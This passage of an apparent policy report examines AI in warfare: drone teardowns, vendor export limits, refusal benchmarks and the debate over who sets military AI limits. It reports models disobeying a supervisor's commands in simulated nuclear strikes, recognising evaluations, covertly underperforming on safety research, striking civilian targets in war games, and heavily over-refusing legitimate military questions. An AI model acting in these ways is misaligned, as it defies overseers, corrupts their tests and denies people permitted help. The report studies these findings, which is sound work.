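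Russian analysts have drawn wrong conclusions from hardware too. A drone company near Moscow took apart a Bumblebee in spring 2025 and said it could fly complex routes without a human pilot. The company nicknamed the drone "Martian" because it guessed that the design came from a NASA Mars helicopter. A second Russian analyst traced the model to a photograph posted by a Reddit user, who had found a broken one in rubbish from a Michigan National Guard site. The analysts were right that the drone resisted jamming and had American connections. But the drone's pilots told Chivers that a person designates every target, a rule that can't be discovered by examining the circuit board.

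### Small vision networks and language models

By early December 2026, no public teardown had identified a language model, or a model that combines language and vision, on a fielded drone. Evidence for such a weapon is very limited. The closest case is an experiment at X-Drone, whose founder told Chivers that the company was linking flight software to large language models so that a soldier could tell a drone to look for a window and fly through it. The founder did not say that any unit had used it.

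The networks that investigators and makers describe are much smaller and do one job, such as finding vehicles in a picture. Ukrainian developers prefer them because they run on cheap chips and a company can quickly retrain them on a few new images. CSIS reports that the defence ministry's team found that several specialised models analysed drone footage much more accurately than one comprehensive model.

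Small networks also fail in ways a person might not. In 2026, Russian crews painted bold stripes on vehicles to confuse Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, says in the university's Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint makes a vehicle look unlike the software's training images. The trick works only until developers retrain the software on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles.

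Bondar's report says Russian developers adapt the general-purpose models Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek for government and military applications, but its account of drones describes vision software. Reports of Russian "AI drones" are therefore not evidence that Llama or DeepSeek is choosing targets during flight.

A small language model could, however, run on the V2U's Jetson Orin board, which the intelligence agency calls a "generative AI supercomputer", according to SMG Conferences' *AI-Enabled Russian Loitering Munition Built on NVIDIA, Sony, Intel Components*. Investigators also couldn't tell from the wreckage whether a chatbot had helped write the drone's code. But on present evidence, the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have little effect on what happens aboard these drones. Rules set by the makers of the drone, the chip and the autopilot matter more.

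### DJI's sales ban

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for consumer drones, says its products are for civilian use. Its distributors agree not to sell them to customers who clearly plan to use them for military purposes, and not to help modify them for military use. On 26 April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion, DJI temporarily suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine.

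DJI's drones kept arriving through other countries' shops, volunteers and resellers. In 2025 CSIS still counted the DJI Mavic among the most common drones on the Ukrainian battlefield, where soldiers call it the "iPhone of drones" because it is easy to fly. Ukraine made 96.2% of the drones its forces used in 2024, so imports were a small share. But a Mavic usually finds and watches targets instead of crashing into them, so it can fly many missions.

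DJI could not see who bought a drone from a shop in Poland, but it had some control after the sale because its drones can receive updates that block flights in certain areas. When Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, asked for help against Russian users in March 2022, DJI offered to block flights across Ukraine if the government formally requested it. DJI had no reliable way to stop only the Russian army's drones, because the block would also have grounded Ukrainian drones and would have missed any drone whose owner kept it offline.

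Makers that support military use can see far more. The American company Skydio, whose software once tracked athletes for consumer videos, sent teams to Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and redesigned its drone after Russian jamming defeated an earlier model. The Bumblebee's developers logged data from combat flights and released software updates that crews downloaded. Drone makers can therefore learn how an army uses their products and change what those products do, but these makers did so with the army's cooperation and to make the drones work better.

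### Nvidia's export and resale terms

Nvidia does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia. In 2025 it said the modules were consumer products for students, developers and start-ups, and "not designed for military purposes". It promised to cut off any distributor it found violating American export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. A year later it described the modules to Kramer in much the same way and acknowledged that they were widely available through resellers.

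Nvidia's threat to distributors gives it leverage only over the companies that buy from it directly. A module costs as little as $249, and a reseller can pass a box of them to a second company, which sells them to a third. Nvidia could trace a captured module to its first buyer if it had good records and the serial number survived. In its two statements, Nvidia doesn't name any distributor it has cut off. Even a successful trace would come after the strike and affect only future sales, because the module works without any connection to Nvidia.

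Nvidia's restriction also depends mainly on who the buyer is. A promise that a chip is not designed for war does not ban its use in war. The German company Quantum Systems puts Jetson Orin computers in its Vector reconnaissance drones, which find targets for Ukrainian strikes, and CSIS counted more than 500 Vector systems in Ukraine. Both armies therefore use the same product to find targets, Ukraine lawfully and Russia despite export controls.

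### ArduPilot and Operation Spiderweb

ArduPilot is a free autopilot program that volunteers and companies have developed since the late 2000s. It keeps a drone stable and flies it along a planned route. Its developers pledge not to knowingly support or facilitate the weaponisation of systems that use it. Like Google's 2018 pledge, theirs covers only their own conduct. But they publish the code under the GNU General Public License, which allows anyone to run the program for any purpose.

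In Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled into the country in lorries. The news site 404 Media reported that footage from the attack showed ArduPilot's software, and Chris Anderson, one of the project's founders, publicly recognised it. ArduPilot is not a targeting model, so its presence does not show that the drones chose which aircraft to hit. Ukrainian companies use it openly in other weapons. According to CSIS, the maker of the ZIR kit uses ArduPilot in its effort to build a drone that can fly, find targets and attack without communication.

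The developers could not see the preparations for Spiderweb or disable the copies of their software in the lorries, just as AI developers cannot monitor or disable model weights that others have downloaded. They can refuse to answer forum questions or accept contributions from someone who is plainly building a weapon, but a competent engineer can work from the public code without their help.

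## What controlled tests show about refusals and reliability

Unlike an autopilot program, a language model can refuse a task. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so they go wherever the model is deployed, and with Claude Gov they were the only technical safeguard Anthropic had left. To enforce a usage policy, a model would have to refuse forbidden uses reliably and still do the permitted work. Researchers have measured how often models refuse military questions and observed how they behave in simulated wars.

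### Two benchmarks with opposite results

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, presented in May 2026) tested 21 models, most of them small or old, on 519 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps course on rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation. Claude, GPT and Gemini models turned each rule into a question with three possible answers, and people checked the output. One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead if the harm is not excessive for the military advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions.

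Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o did best, with 95.4% correct, and Mistral 7B did worst, with 81.1%. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most questions, but only 9 (1.7%), and most models refused none. The paper's counts do not add up exactly, but the discrepancies are too small to affect the main result. Removing 21 duplicates from 545 draft questions leaves 524, and the five unaccounted for may be ones the reviewers disagreed about. The accuracy table also lists only 20 models.

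Two months earlier, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had found almost the opposite in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They work for EdgeRunner AI, the start-up that adapted OpenAI's gpt-oss for military use. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might commonly ask and that a model was likely to refuse. The team tested 31 public models and 3 of its own on these questions. Among the public models, the rate of hard refusals, meaning those made for safety or policy reasons, ranged from 25.8% to 98.2%.

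| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected or left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 45.1% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0% |
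| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0% |

EdgeRunner sells military models, so it benefits from evidence that ordinary ones are unsuitable, and it keeps the veterans' questions private. But its scoring method may make the tested models look more helpful than they were. A program searched each response for phrases such as "I can't", and another model classified only the responses that contained one, so a vague reply without such a phrase counted as an answer.

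EdgeRunner's own adaptation of gpt-oss refused 96.7% of the questions, almost exactly as many as the original, so training on military documents had left the refusals in place. However, anyone who has a model's weights, as users of open models do, can remove most of its refusals.

### Why the results differ

The choice of models explains only a small part of the difference. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions and none of the multiple-choice ones. DeepSeek R1 refused less than any other public model on the veterans' test but had the second-highest refusal rate on ARMOR.

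The wording of the questions matters more. Johns and colleagues checked their questions by hand to keep out violent language, so that refusals would reflect a model's grasp of military rules and not its reaction to alarming words. EdgeRunner's veterans deliberately chose questions likely to be refused. Neither set is a fair sample of what soldiers ask, so the refusal rate in ordinary military work probably lies between the two results. EdgeRunner also had three models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions. Every public model refused these less often, and DeepSeek R1's refusal rate fell from 25.8% to 8.9%.

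Question format also has a large effect. A multiple-choice question requires the model to pick a letter, while an open question requires it to give information that someone could act on. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise a government on nuclear policy by choosing between courses of action. In the crisis scenarios, one option was always to use nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took both this test and the veterans'. GPT-5.2 refused nearly all of the veterans' questions, but on this test it, like every other model, gave a valid answer more than 99% of the time.

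These results are for public models. Neither refusal benchmark included Claude Gov, and a developer can train a government version to refuse less.

### Violent words and forbidden uses

A ban on autonomous weapons depends on whether a person chooses the target, but models' refusals depend largely on how a request is worded. In the ARMOR test, words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seem to have been enough to make Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refuse questions about lawful conduct. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that four small open-weight models refused more often when users began by claiming official authority. The effect was much weaker in German than in French. A model cannot check such a claim and could reasonably ignore it, but the claim gives it no reason to suspect a forbidden purpose.

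Models do much better when a user openly asks for something illegal. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models 322 prompts that asked for violations of the law of war. Most models refused more than 90% of them, and GPT-4o refused over 98%, according to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). Mavi and colleagues found more gaps in refusals when a prompt used technical language or asked for code. So training can make a model refuse a plainly worded request for a war crime, but a developer's red line may also forbid things that American law allows, such as autonomous weapons.

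Suppose a developer bans the use of its model in weapons that attack without a human decision. Two units send the model the same three requests, asking it to label the objects in some pictures, sort the labels by score, and put the result in a table. In the first unit, an officer reads the table and decides what to do, while in the second, an ordinary program passes the top row to a drone, which attacks. The developer permits the first use and forbids the second, but the model receives the same requests from both units, so it can only help both or refuse both. None of the requests mentions violence, and the second unit could send each one to a different company's model.

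A model could therefore refuse every violent request and still contribute to a forbidden weapon. To measure compliance with a red line, researchers would need pairs of tasks that are identical except for how the output is used, and they would have to give the model that information. A model that operated the whole system might detect the connection to the drone and refuse because of it, but the customer sets up the system and decides what information the model receives.

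Refusing too much also weakens the safeguard in the long run. The veterans wrote questions they considered legitimate, and soldiers need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. A military that gets no answer to nine out of ten such questions has good reason to demand a model that refuses less, and the developer may then remove useful refusals along with the pointless ones.

### Choosing targets in simulated wars

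A model can also propose unlawful actions without being asked. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each conflict, a single model played all six invented countries for 14 turns. Every country chose three actions per turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the 30 options were strikes: five on military targets, five on sites with both military and civilian uses, such as power plants, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

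Gemini 2.5 struck at least one civilian target in 16.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7%. Yet GPT-4o refused nearly every openly illegal request in the other test. Drinkall argues that testing whether a model refuses explicit violations may not be enough to assess its legal and moral risks.

Civilian strikes were a small share of the models' actions. The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, and even Llama 3.1 averaged only 3.5 civilian strikes. But a commander could not accept a planning tool that recommended bombing a hospital once in every few hundred suggestions. Strikes on civilian or mixed-use sites also became more harmful as the conflicts went on, with the average estimated civilian casualties per strike rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

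Half the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and no human players took the same test. The menu also labelled each target clearly, so when the models chose to attack something called a civilian hospital, the failure was one of judgement, not recognition. In Minab, the failure was one of recognition, because the American database listed a school as a military site.

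### Nuclear crises and repeated questions

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crisis games against one another and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions.

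GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. A tester who had tried only games without deadlines would have considered it fairly restrained. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may explain some of the difference. Payne also programmed random accidents that replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of such an accident.

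Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, found far less nuclear use than Payne's tournament did. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the framing, and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions, whereas a game in Payne's tournament lasted almost 16 turns on average, with an opponent provoking the model, and counted as nuclear if a model crossed the threshold once. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so its apparent restraint depended heavily on the set-up, and neither study's figure is a forecast for a real crisis.

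The repeated questions provide the clearest evidence of unreliability. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

The advice also depended on the country. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine, so it is weaker evidence of a fault than the disagreement between identical runs.

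*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with 12 models in which models sometimes launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. The paper adds that no method currently exists to verify that an advanced model will not escalate catastrophically in military use.

### Are the models ready for autonomous weapons?

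Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company did not rule out such weapons permanently and accepted that they might prove "critical for national defense", according to *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris. Anthropic's objection is therefore partly technical, and experiments can support or weaken it.

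The experiments support the claim that language models are too unreliable to choose targets by themselves. The models' recommendations changed from one run to the next and with the framing of the problem, and some models picked legally protected targets. If no person is there to reject a bad recommendation, it becomes a strike. Even in the ARMOR test, where they scored high, models were better at spotting relevant facts than at weighing considerations such as civilian harm and military advantage. Johns and colleagues warn that a strong score is not evidence of readiness for autonomous use.

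But these researchers gave the models written descriptions and did not test any weapons, so the results do not show how well a model can tell a launcher from a lorry in a blurred image or cope with jamming and decoys. They are even less informative about the small vision networks that guide most of the AI drones in Ukraine.

It is also unclear how reliable a model would have to be. Soldiers make mistakes too, and a supporter of autonomous weapons could argue that a machine only has to make fewer. Payne cites a 2024 study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The result supports Anthropic's position, but the study tested one scenario with models that are now old.

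The same evidence complicates Anthropic's position, because inconsistent advice is also a problem in decision support, which the company allowed. An officer can reject a bad recommendation, but only with enough time and information to recognise it. The experiments are a reason for caution about both decision support and autonomous use, so they do not by themselves justify allowing the first but not the second.

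### Newer models

The newest models in these experiments included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Developers have since released much more capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which may follow instructions and weigh evidence better. Earlier results are mixed on whether greater ability helps. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the small Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in the experiment with 12 models, better reasoning did not reduce the risk of catastrophic choices.

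Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in the later benchmark. The set-ups were so different that this may not show any improvement. Anthropic's claim was well supported for the models available in early 2026, when the company made it, but someone would have to run the tests again to know whether it holds for the models of December 2026.

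New tests may also be harder to interpret. The news site Transformer reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra can recognise when someone is evaluating it, and that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, thought this made its own tests less useful. A model that recognises a simulated war as a test might behave more cautiously in the simulation than on a military network.

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic would secretly alter a future model, but a model might also do poor work on tasks it objects to even if its developer did not intend it. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) offers some evidence for this second possibility. GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without disclosing it, though OpenAI did not test military work. Hidden underperformance would be a bad way to enforce a usage policy because an officer may not be able to tell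 that a target list is poor, whereas after an open refusal the officer at least knows that the answer is missing.

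## The arguments over who should set the limits

Tests can measure how often a model fails, but someone still has to decide how much failure is acceptable and which uses to forbid. The Trump administration and its supporters want elected officials to decide. Anthropic wants developers to keep a few prohibitions of their own. Others, including critics of both sides, want legislatures and treaties to set the limits, and some researchers want armed forces to keep commercial general-purpose models out of targeting.

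### The private veto

The first argument for government control is accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses AI in war but not the chief executive of Anthropic. Writing for the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the terms of war belong to "those most accountable to the American people". Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that becomes part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

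The other half of the case concerns the troops. AFPI told the D.C. Circuit that a vendor able to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. The majority accepted a similar argument. O’Neill (2026) put AFPI's point more bluntly in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*: "operational control can't rest with a private permission structure."

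Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the best concrete example. According to The New American, a conservative magazine, Michael said that a Chinese hypersonic missile might leave 90 seconds to respond and that a human operator may not be able to pick it out by eye. Michael considered an autonomous counterattack low-risk because it would take place in space. Michael also said Anthropic had offered to grant exceptions to its red lines by telephone, and an officer with 90 seconds has no time for a phone call. But the two sides could have agreed on an exception for missile defence in advance, and a ban on *lethal* autonomous warfare probably wouldn't cover a shot at an unmanned missile anyway. The example is little help in judging a drone that hunts for soldiers in a village, where a wrong choice kills civilians.

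"Veto" also overstates what Anthropic had. The company could not block a request or switch Claude off, and the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. AFPI itself makes this point in *In Claude We Trust?*, which says that Palantir was ready to take over Project Maven when Google withdrew and that hundreds of companies that don't use Claude want the same work. If that is right, a supplier's refusal delays the military and perhaps leaves it with a worse product, but it does not stop an operation.

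A supporter of the government could answer that time matters in a war, and the Pentagon needed months to remove Claude. Amodei said Anthropic had "offered continuity" and was also worried about service being interrupted, The Daily Wire reported. But a less cooperative company might not make that offer.

The danger to troops comes from a supplier's power to disable a model, and President Trump's June memorandum already tells agencies to eliminate that power. A restriction that exists only in a contract can't make a system fail in the middle of a battle, so the government's case against one rests mostly on accountability. People can accept that case without wanting autonomous weapons. A Fox News opinion piece, for example, accepts "firm boundaries" on what armed forces may delegate to machines but opposes giving any corporation "an effective veto over how America defends itself".

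### What developers know

Developers answer that they understand their models' failures better than their customers do. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, quotes Amodei as writing that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The group adds that companies' internal safety policies are often more detailed and technically grounded than people assume, and that companies often introduce safeguards sooner than governments do.

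Knowing how a tool fails is a good reason to warn the customer, but less obviously a reason to decide for them. An engineer can say that a bridge will carry thirty tonnes, and an army under fire may still send a forty-tonne tank across because every other choice is worse. The reply is that Anthropic did not decide for the officials whom AFPI calls accountable, because they had agreed to its restrictions. Rosen points out that the administration accepted them when it awarded the company a contract in July 2025.

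The reliability argument also supports the red line on autonomous weapons much better than the one on mass surveillance. A perfectly accurate Claude would make autonomous weapons safer but mass surveillance more dangerous. On surveillance, Anthropic relies mainly on a political judgement. According to the news site Zeale, the company recognises that the department makes military decisions, but says that in "a narrow set of cases" AI can undermine democratic values. Engineers have no special authority on democratic values, so to justify that red line Anthropic has to show that the law leaves a gap.

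Even a well-justified red line holds only while the customer needs the company that set it. The Internet Governance Project, which broadly supports Anthropic, concedes that a more accommodating competitor can immediately undercut a company that refuses. OpenAI reached its classified deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline. The public cannot count on companies to turn down money, though they sometimes do. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

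### Autonomous weapons and a policy the Pentagon can rewrite

The two sides would have had little to argue about if the law already forbade everything that the red lines forbid. Zeale reported that Michael had argued the department would never engage in mass domestic surveillance because it is already unlawful. In that case, the only drawback for the Pentagon in accepting Anthropic's ban on it would have been that a supplier could complain about what the ban covered.

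Nobody can make the same claim about autonomous weapons, because American law does not prohibit them. The most specific limits are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2023 with its deputy secretary's approval. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) credits the directive with ensuring that such weapons work as intended, stay within a set area and can be stopped. He warns against a rapid rewrite that shortens testing or reduces commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

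Suppose a contractor offers the Pentagon a drone that uses a commercial model to choose targets anywhere within an hour's flight. Under the current policy, reviewers could reject it because nobody has limited where it may attack. If the Secretary signed a new directive that dropped the requirement for such a limit, the drone could immediately become a permitted use without any change to the developer's contract. If that contract allowed "any lawful use", the developer would have no grounds to object.

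The Pentagon's January strategy gives some reason to expect looser rules. Rosen quotes it as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But the June memorandum that ordered the update also calls for reliable and controllable AI systems, and the White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An update that followed this definition could be stricter than the 2023 text in places.

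Even then, the word "lawful" would set limits. Under the law of armed conflict, attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians and may not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage they expect. A Secretary cannot repeal those rules by memorandum. But they contain no general requirement that a person choose each target, so a developer that objects to machines choosing even legitimate targets needs its own rule.

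The Pentagon's lawyers can also interpret the directive in cases where it is unclear how it applies. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks from the original group, or who is responsible if they attack something else.

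The government has a serious defence of this vagueness. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of human judgement depends on where and how a weapon operates. A system that shoots down missiles over open sea needs less supervision than one that attacks vehicles in a town. A fixed rule might be too strict for the first and too lax for the second. This is a good argument for flexible rules, but it doesn't justify letting the department that uses the weapons be the sole interpreter of those rules.

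### Personal data for sale

The gap in the law is clearer with data that the government buys. Apps and websites record where people go and what they read, and data brokers compile and sell the records. The fullest account of military purchases is in a court brief attached to the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology filed in Anthropic's appeal.

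In a 2021 memorandum, the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its analysts could search the data with approval from the agency's own officials. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a product that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and trace where one of them has been. Another supplier, X-Mode, paid app developers to include its code and sold the resulting data to US military customers. Its sources included a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps.

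The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires a warrant, court order or subpoena when the government demands certain data from communications and computing companies, but it does not apply when the government buys such records from a broker. The Pentagon maintains that its purchases also fall outside the main law on foreign intelligence surveillance. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to get seven days of a person's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency calls that decision "narrow" and says it does not address buying data.

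The records are hard to use without AI. A dataset may contain the movements of thousands of phones without names. An analyst can identify one phone's user by comparing where the phone is at night and during the working day with other records. Doing this for thousands of phones would take a team weeks or months. A model can do much of the work in moments and combine the results with web browsing records and social media posts. Each step may be lawful under the government's interpretation of the law, even if the result is a file on everyone in a city.

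According to the Internet Governance Project, Anthropic asked the Pentagon for contract language forbidding the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, and the Pentagon refused. That is strong evidence that the two sides regarded "lawful" and "no mass surveillance" as different limits. OpenAI's amended agreement shows that the Pentagon could accept some form of restriction on purchased data.

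ACLU lawyers add that the government often decides in secret what the law means. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency collected records of virtually every phone call to, from or within the United States under a law that covered records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. The government had privately concluded that almost all call records were relevant because some might be useful later. A contractor that had promised to support any lawful use could not have known about that interpretation or disputed it.

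So requiring that uses be legal is not enough to prevent mass surveillance under current law. The developers' red lines have gaps too. The brief cites reporting that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools on data collected under the foreign intelligence surveillance law, which can include Americans' messages to people abroad. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's agreement prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. An analyst could therefore use the same technique to track a foreign commander's phone to a house, and the house could become a target without anyone crossing the surveillance red line.

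### What Congress has done

Many on both sides of the dispute think Congress should fill these gaps. In a statement defending Anthropic, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, defence and AI leaders said that defining and enforcing the red lines "should be the responsibility of Congress". *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro 2026) had called for the same before the talks collapsed. AFPI, which sides with the government, also says the argument over surveillance belongs in Congress. Rosen, who makes the fullest case, argues that safeguards in contracts come from hurried private talks without congressional oversight and are "not a substitute for governance frameworks". A statute would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon could not escape it by switching from Claude to Grok.

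The usual objection is that legislation is too slow and rigid. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), gives this some support. Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, and the act for 2026 required the Pentagon to develop a common method for assessing its AI models. The method isn't due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems, by which time developers will have replaced today's models several times. The commentary proposes writing rules that expire after a year or two, so that Congress has to revisit them.

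The binding rules so far mainly require the Pentagon to report to Congress. Under the 2024 act, it must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, so they should know about any update it hasn't made public. The 2025 act requires yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act adds written notice within 30 days whenever the Pentagon waives the directive's review, with the reason and expected duration. Congress therefore learns about a waiver after it has taken effect and would have to pass another law to reverse it.

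The proposals for 2027 go further. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a text that would turn the directive's review process into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that operators would have to be able to supervise and stop the systems, which would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The text would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The target-selection records would be especially valuable because investigators currently have no public way to connect a model's output to a strike.

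But the Senate text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons. It relies on the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not address waivers. It assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check the systems, but the administration has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills, so it would do less to limit surveillance that uses purchased data.

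The House Armed Services Committee's section on autonomous and AI-enabled systems is shorter. Basumallik and colleagues write that it would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify which commanders authorise, supervise and end the use of force. It would also cover AI used for "target development", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, so it would apply to the analyst's ranked list of vehicles. The House version leaves more of the rules' content to the Pentagon but covers decision support more explicitly.

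Senator Adam Schiff introduced a stricter bill on 8 June, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026). It would make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed. An unmanned weapon that lost communications could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. That would rule out an American version of the Russian drones that appear to choose their own targets after launch, but allow software that follows a selected target through jamming. The bill's safety requirements cover AI that recommends or prioritises targets only in autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems, so they might not cover a ranked list of targets on an officer's screen.

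None of these proposals was law by mid-October. The full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version was still the committee's text, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress can write flat prohibitions, as it did in the 2026 act, which bans certain foreign AI products, including DeepSeek. But that ban is based on where a product comes from rather than what the military does with it.

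### Rules and statements outside the United States

The European Union has the most extensive AI law, but it does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, concludes that a European company that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract, with no regulator to support it. Because the exemption covers only exclusive uses, a company that sells a general-purpose model to the public must still follow the law in its civilian business, while a version made only for an army falls outside it.

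States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. In 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, called for expert talks. A formal group of government experts followed and was still working on a draft in 2025. The UN's New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, but Just Security reported in July that the talks had not reached their main goals, partly because governments disagreed about definitions. The convention's members also decide by consensus, so any one country can block a text.

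Supporters of a treaty argue that no army wants to be the only one to hold back. Sceptics reply that a treaty would restrain only the countries that obey it. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to verify software that an update can switch from supervised to autonomous. The same update would also get around a company's red line, and a treaty would at least give officers and courts a common rule to apply after a violation was discovered.

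Presidents Trump and Xi reached a much looser understanding, if officials' accounts of their talks in Shenzhen in November 2026 are right. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, but no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. In China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front*, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither phrase specifies what the human has to do, and a commander who launches a swarm and then stops supervising it has still been involved in a decision.

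| Measure | Status | Effect on military use |
|---|---|---|
| US defence acts for 2024 to 2026 | Law | The Pentagon must report changes to its directive, deployments and waivers |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Binds the department until it rewrites or waives the policy |
| June 2026 memorandum | Presidential order | Binds agencies, but gives outsiders no right to sue |
| 2027 defence bill | House bill and Senate committee text in mid-October | None until Congress agrees on a text and it becomes law |
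| Schiff's bill | Introduced June 2026 | None unless Congress passes it |
| EU AI Act | Law | Excludes systems used only for military purposes |
| UN talks | No treaty as of July 2026 | None |
| Trump-Xi understanding | Officials' oral accounts | Political only |

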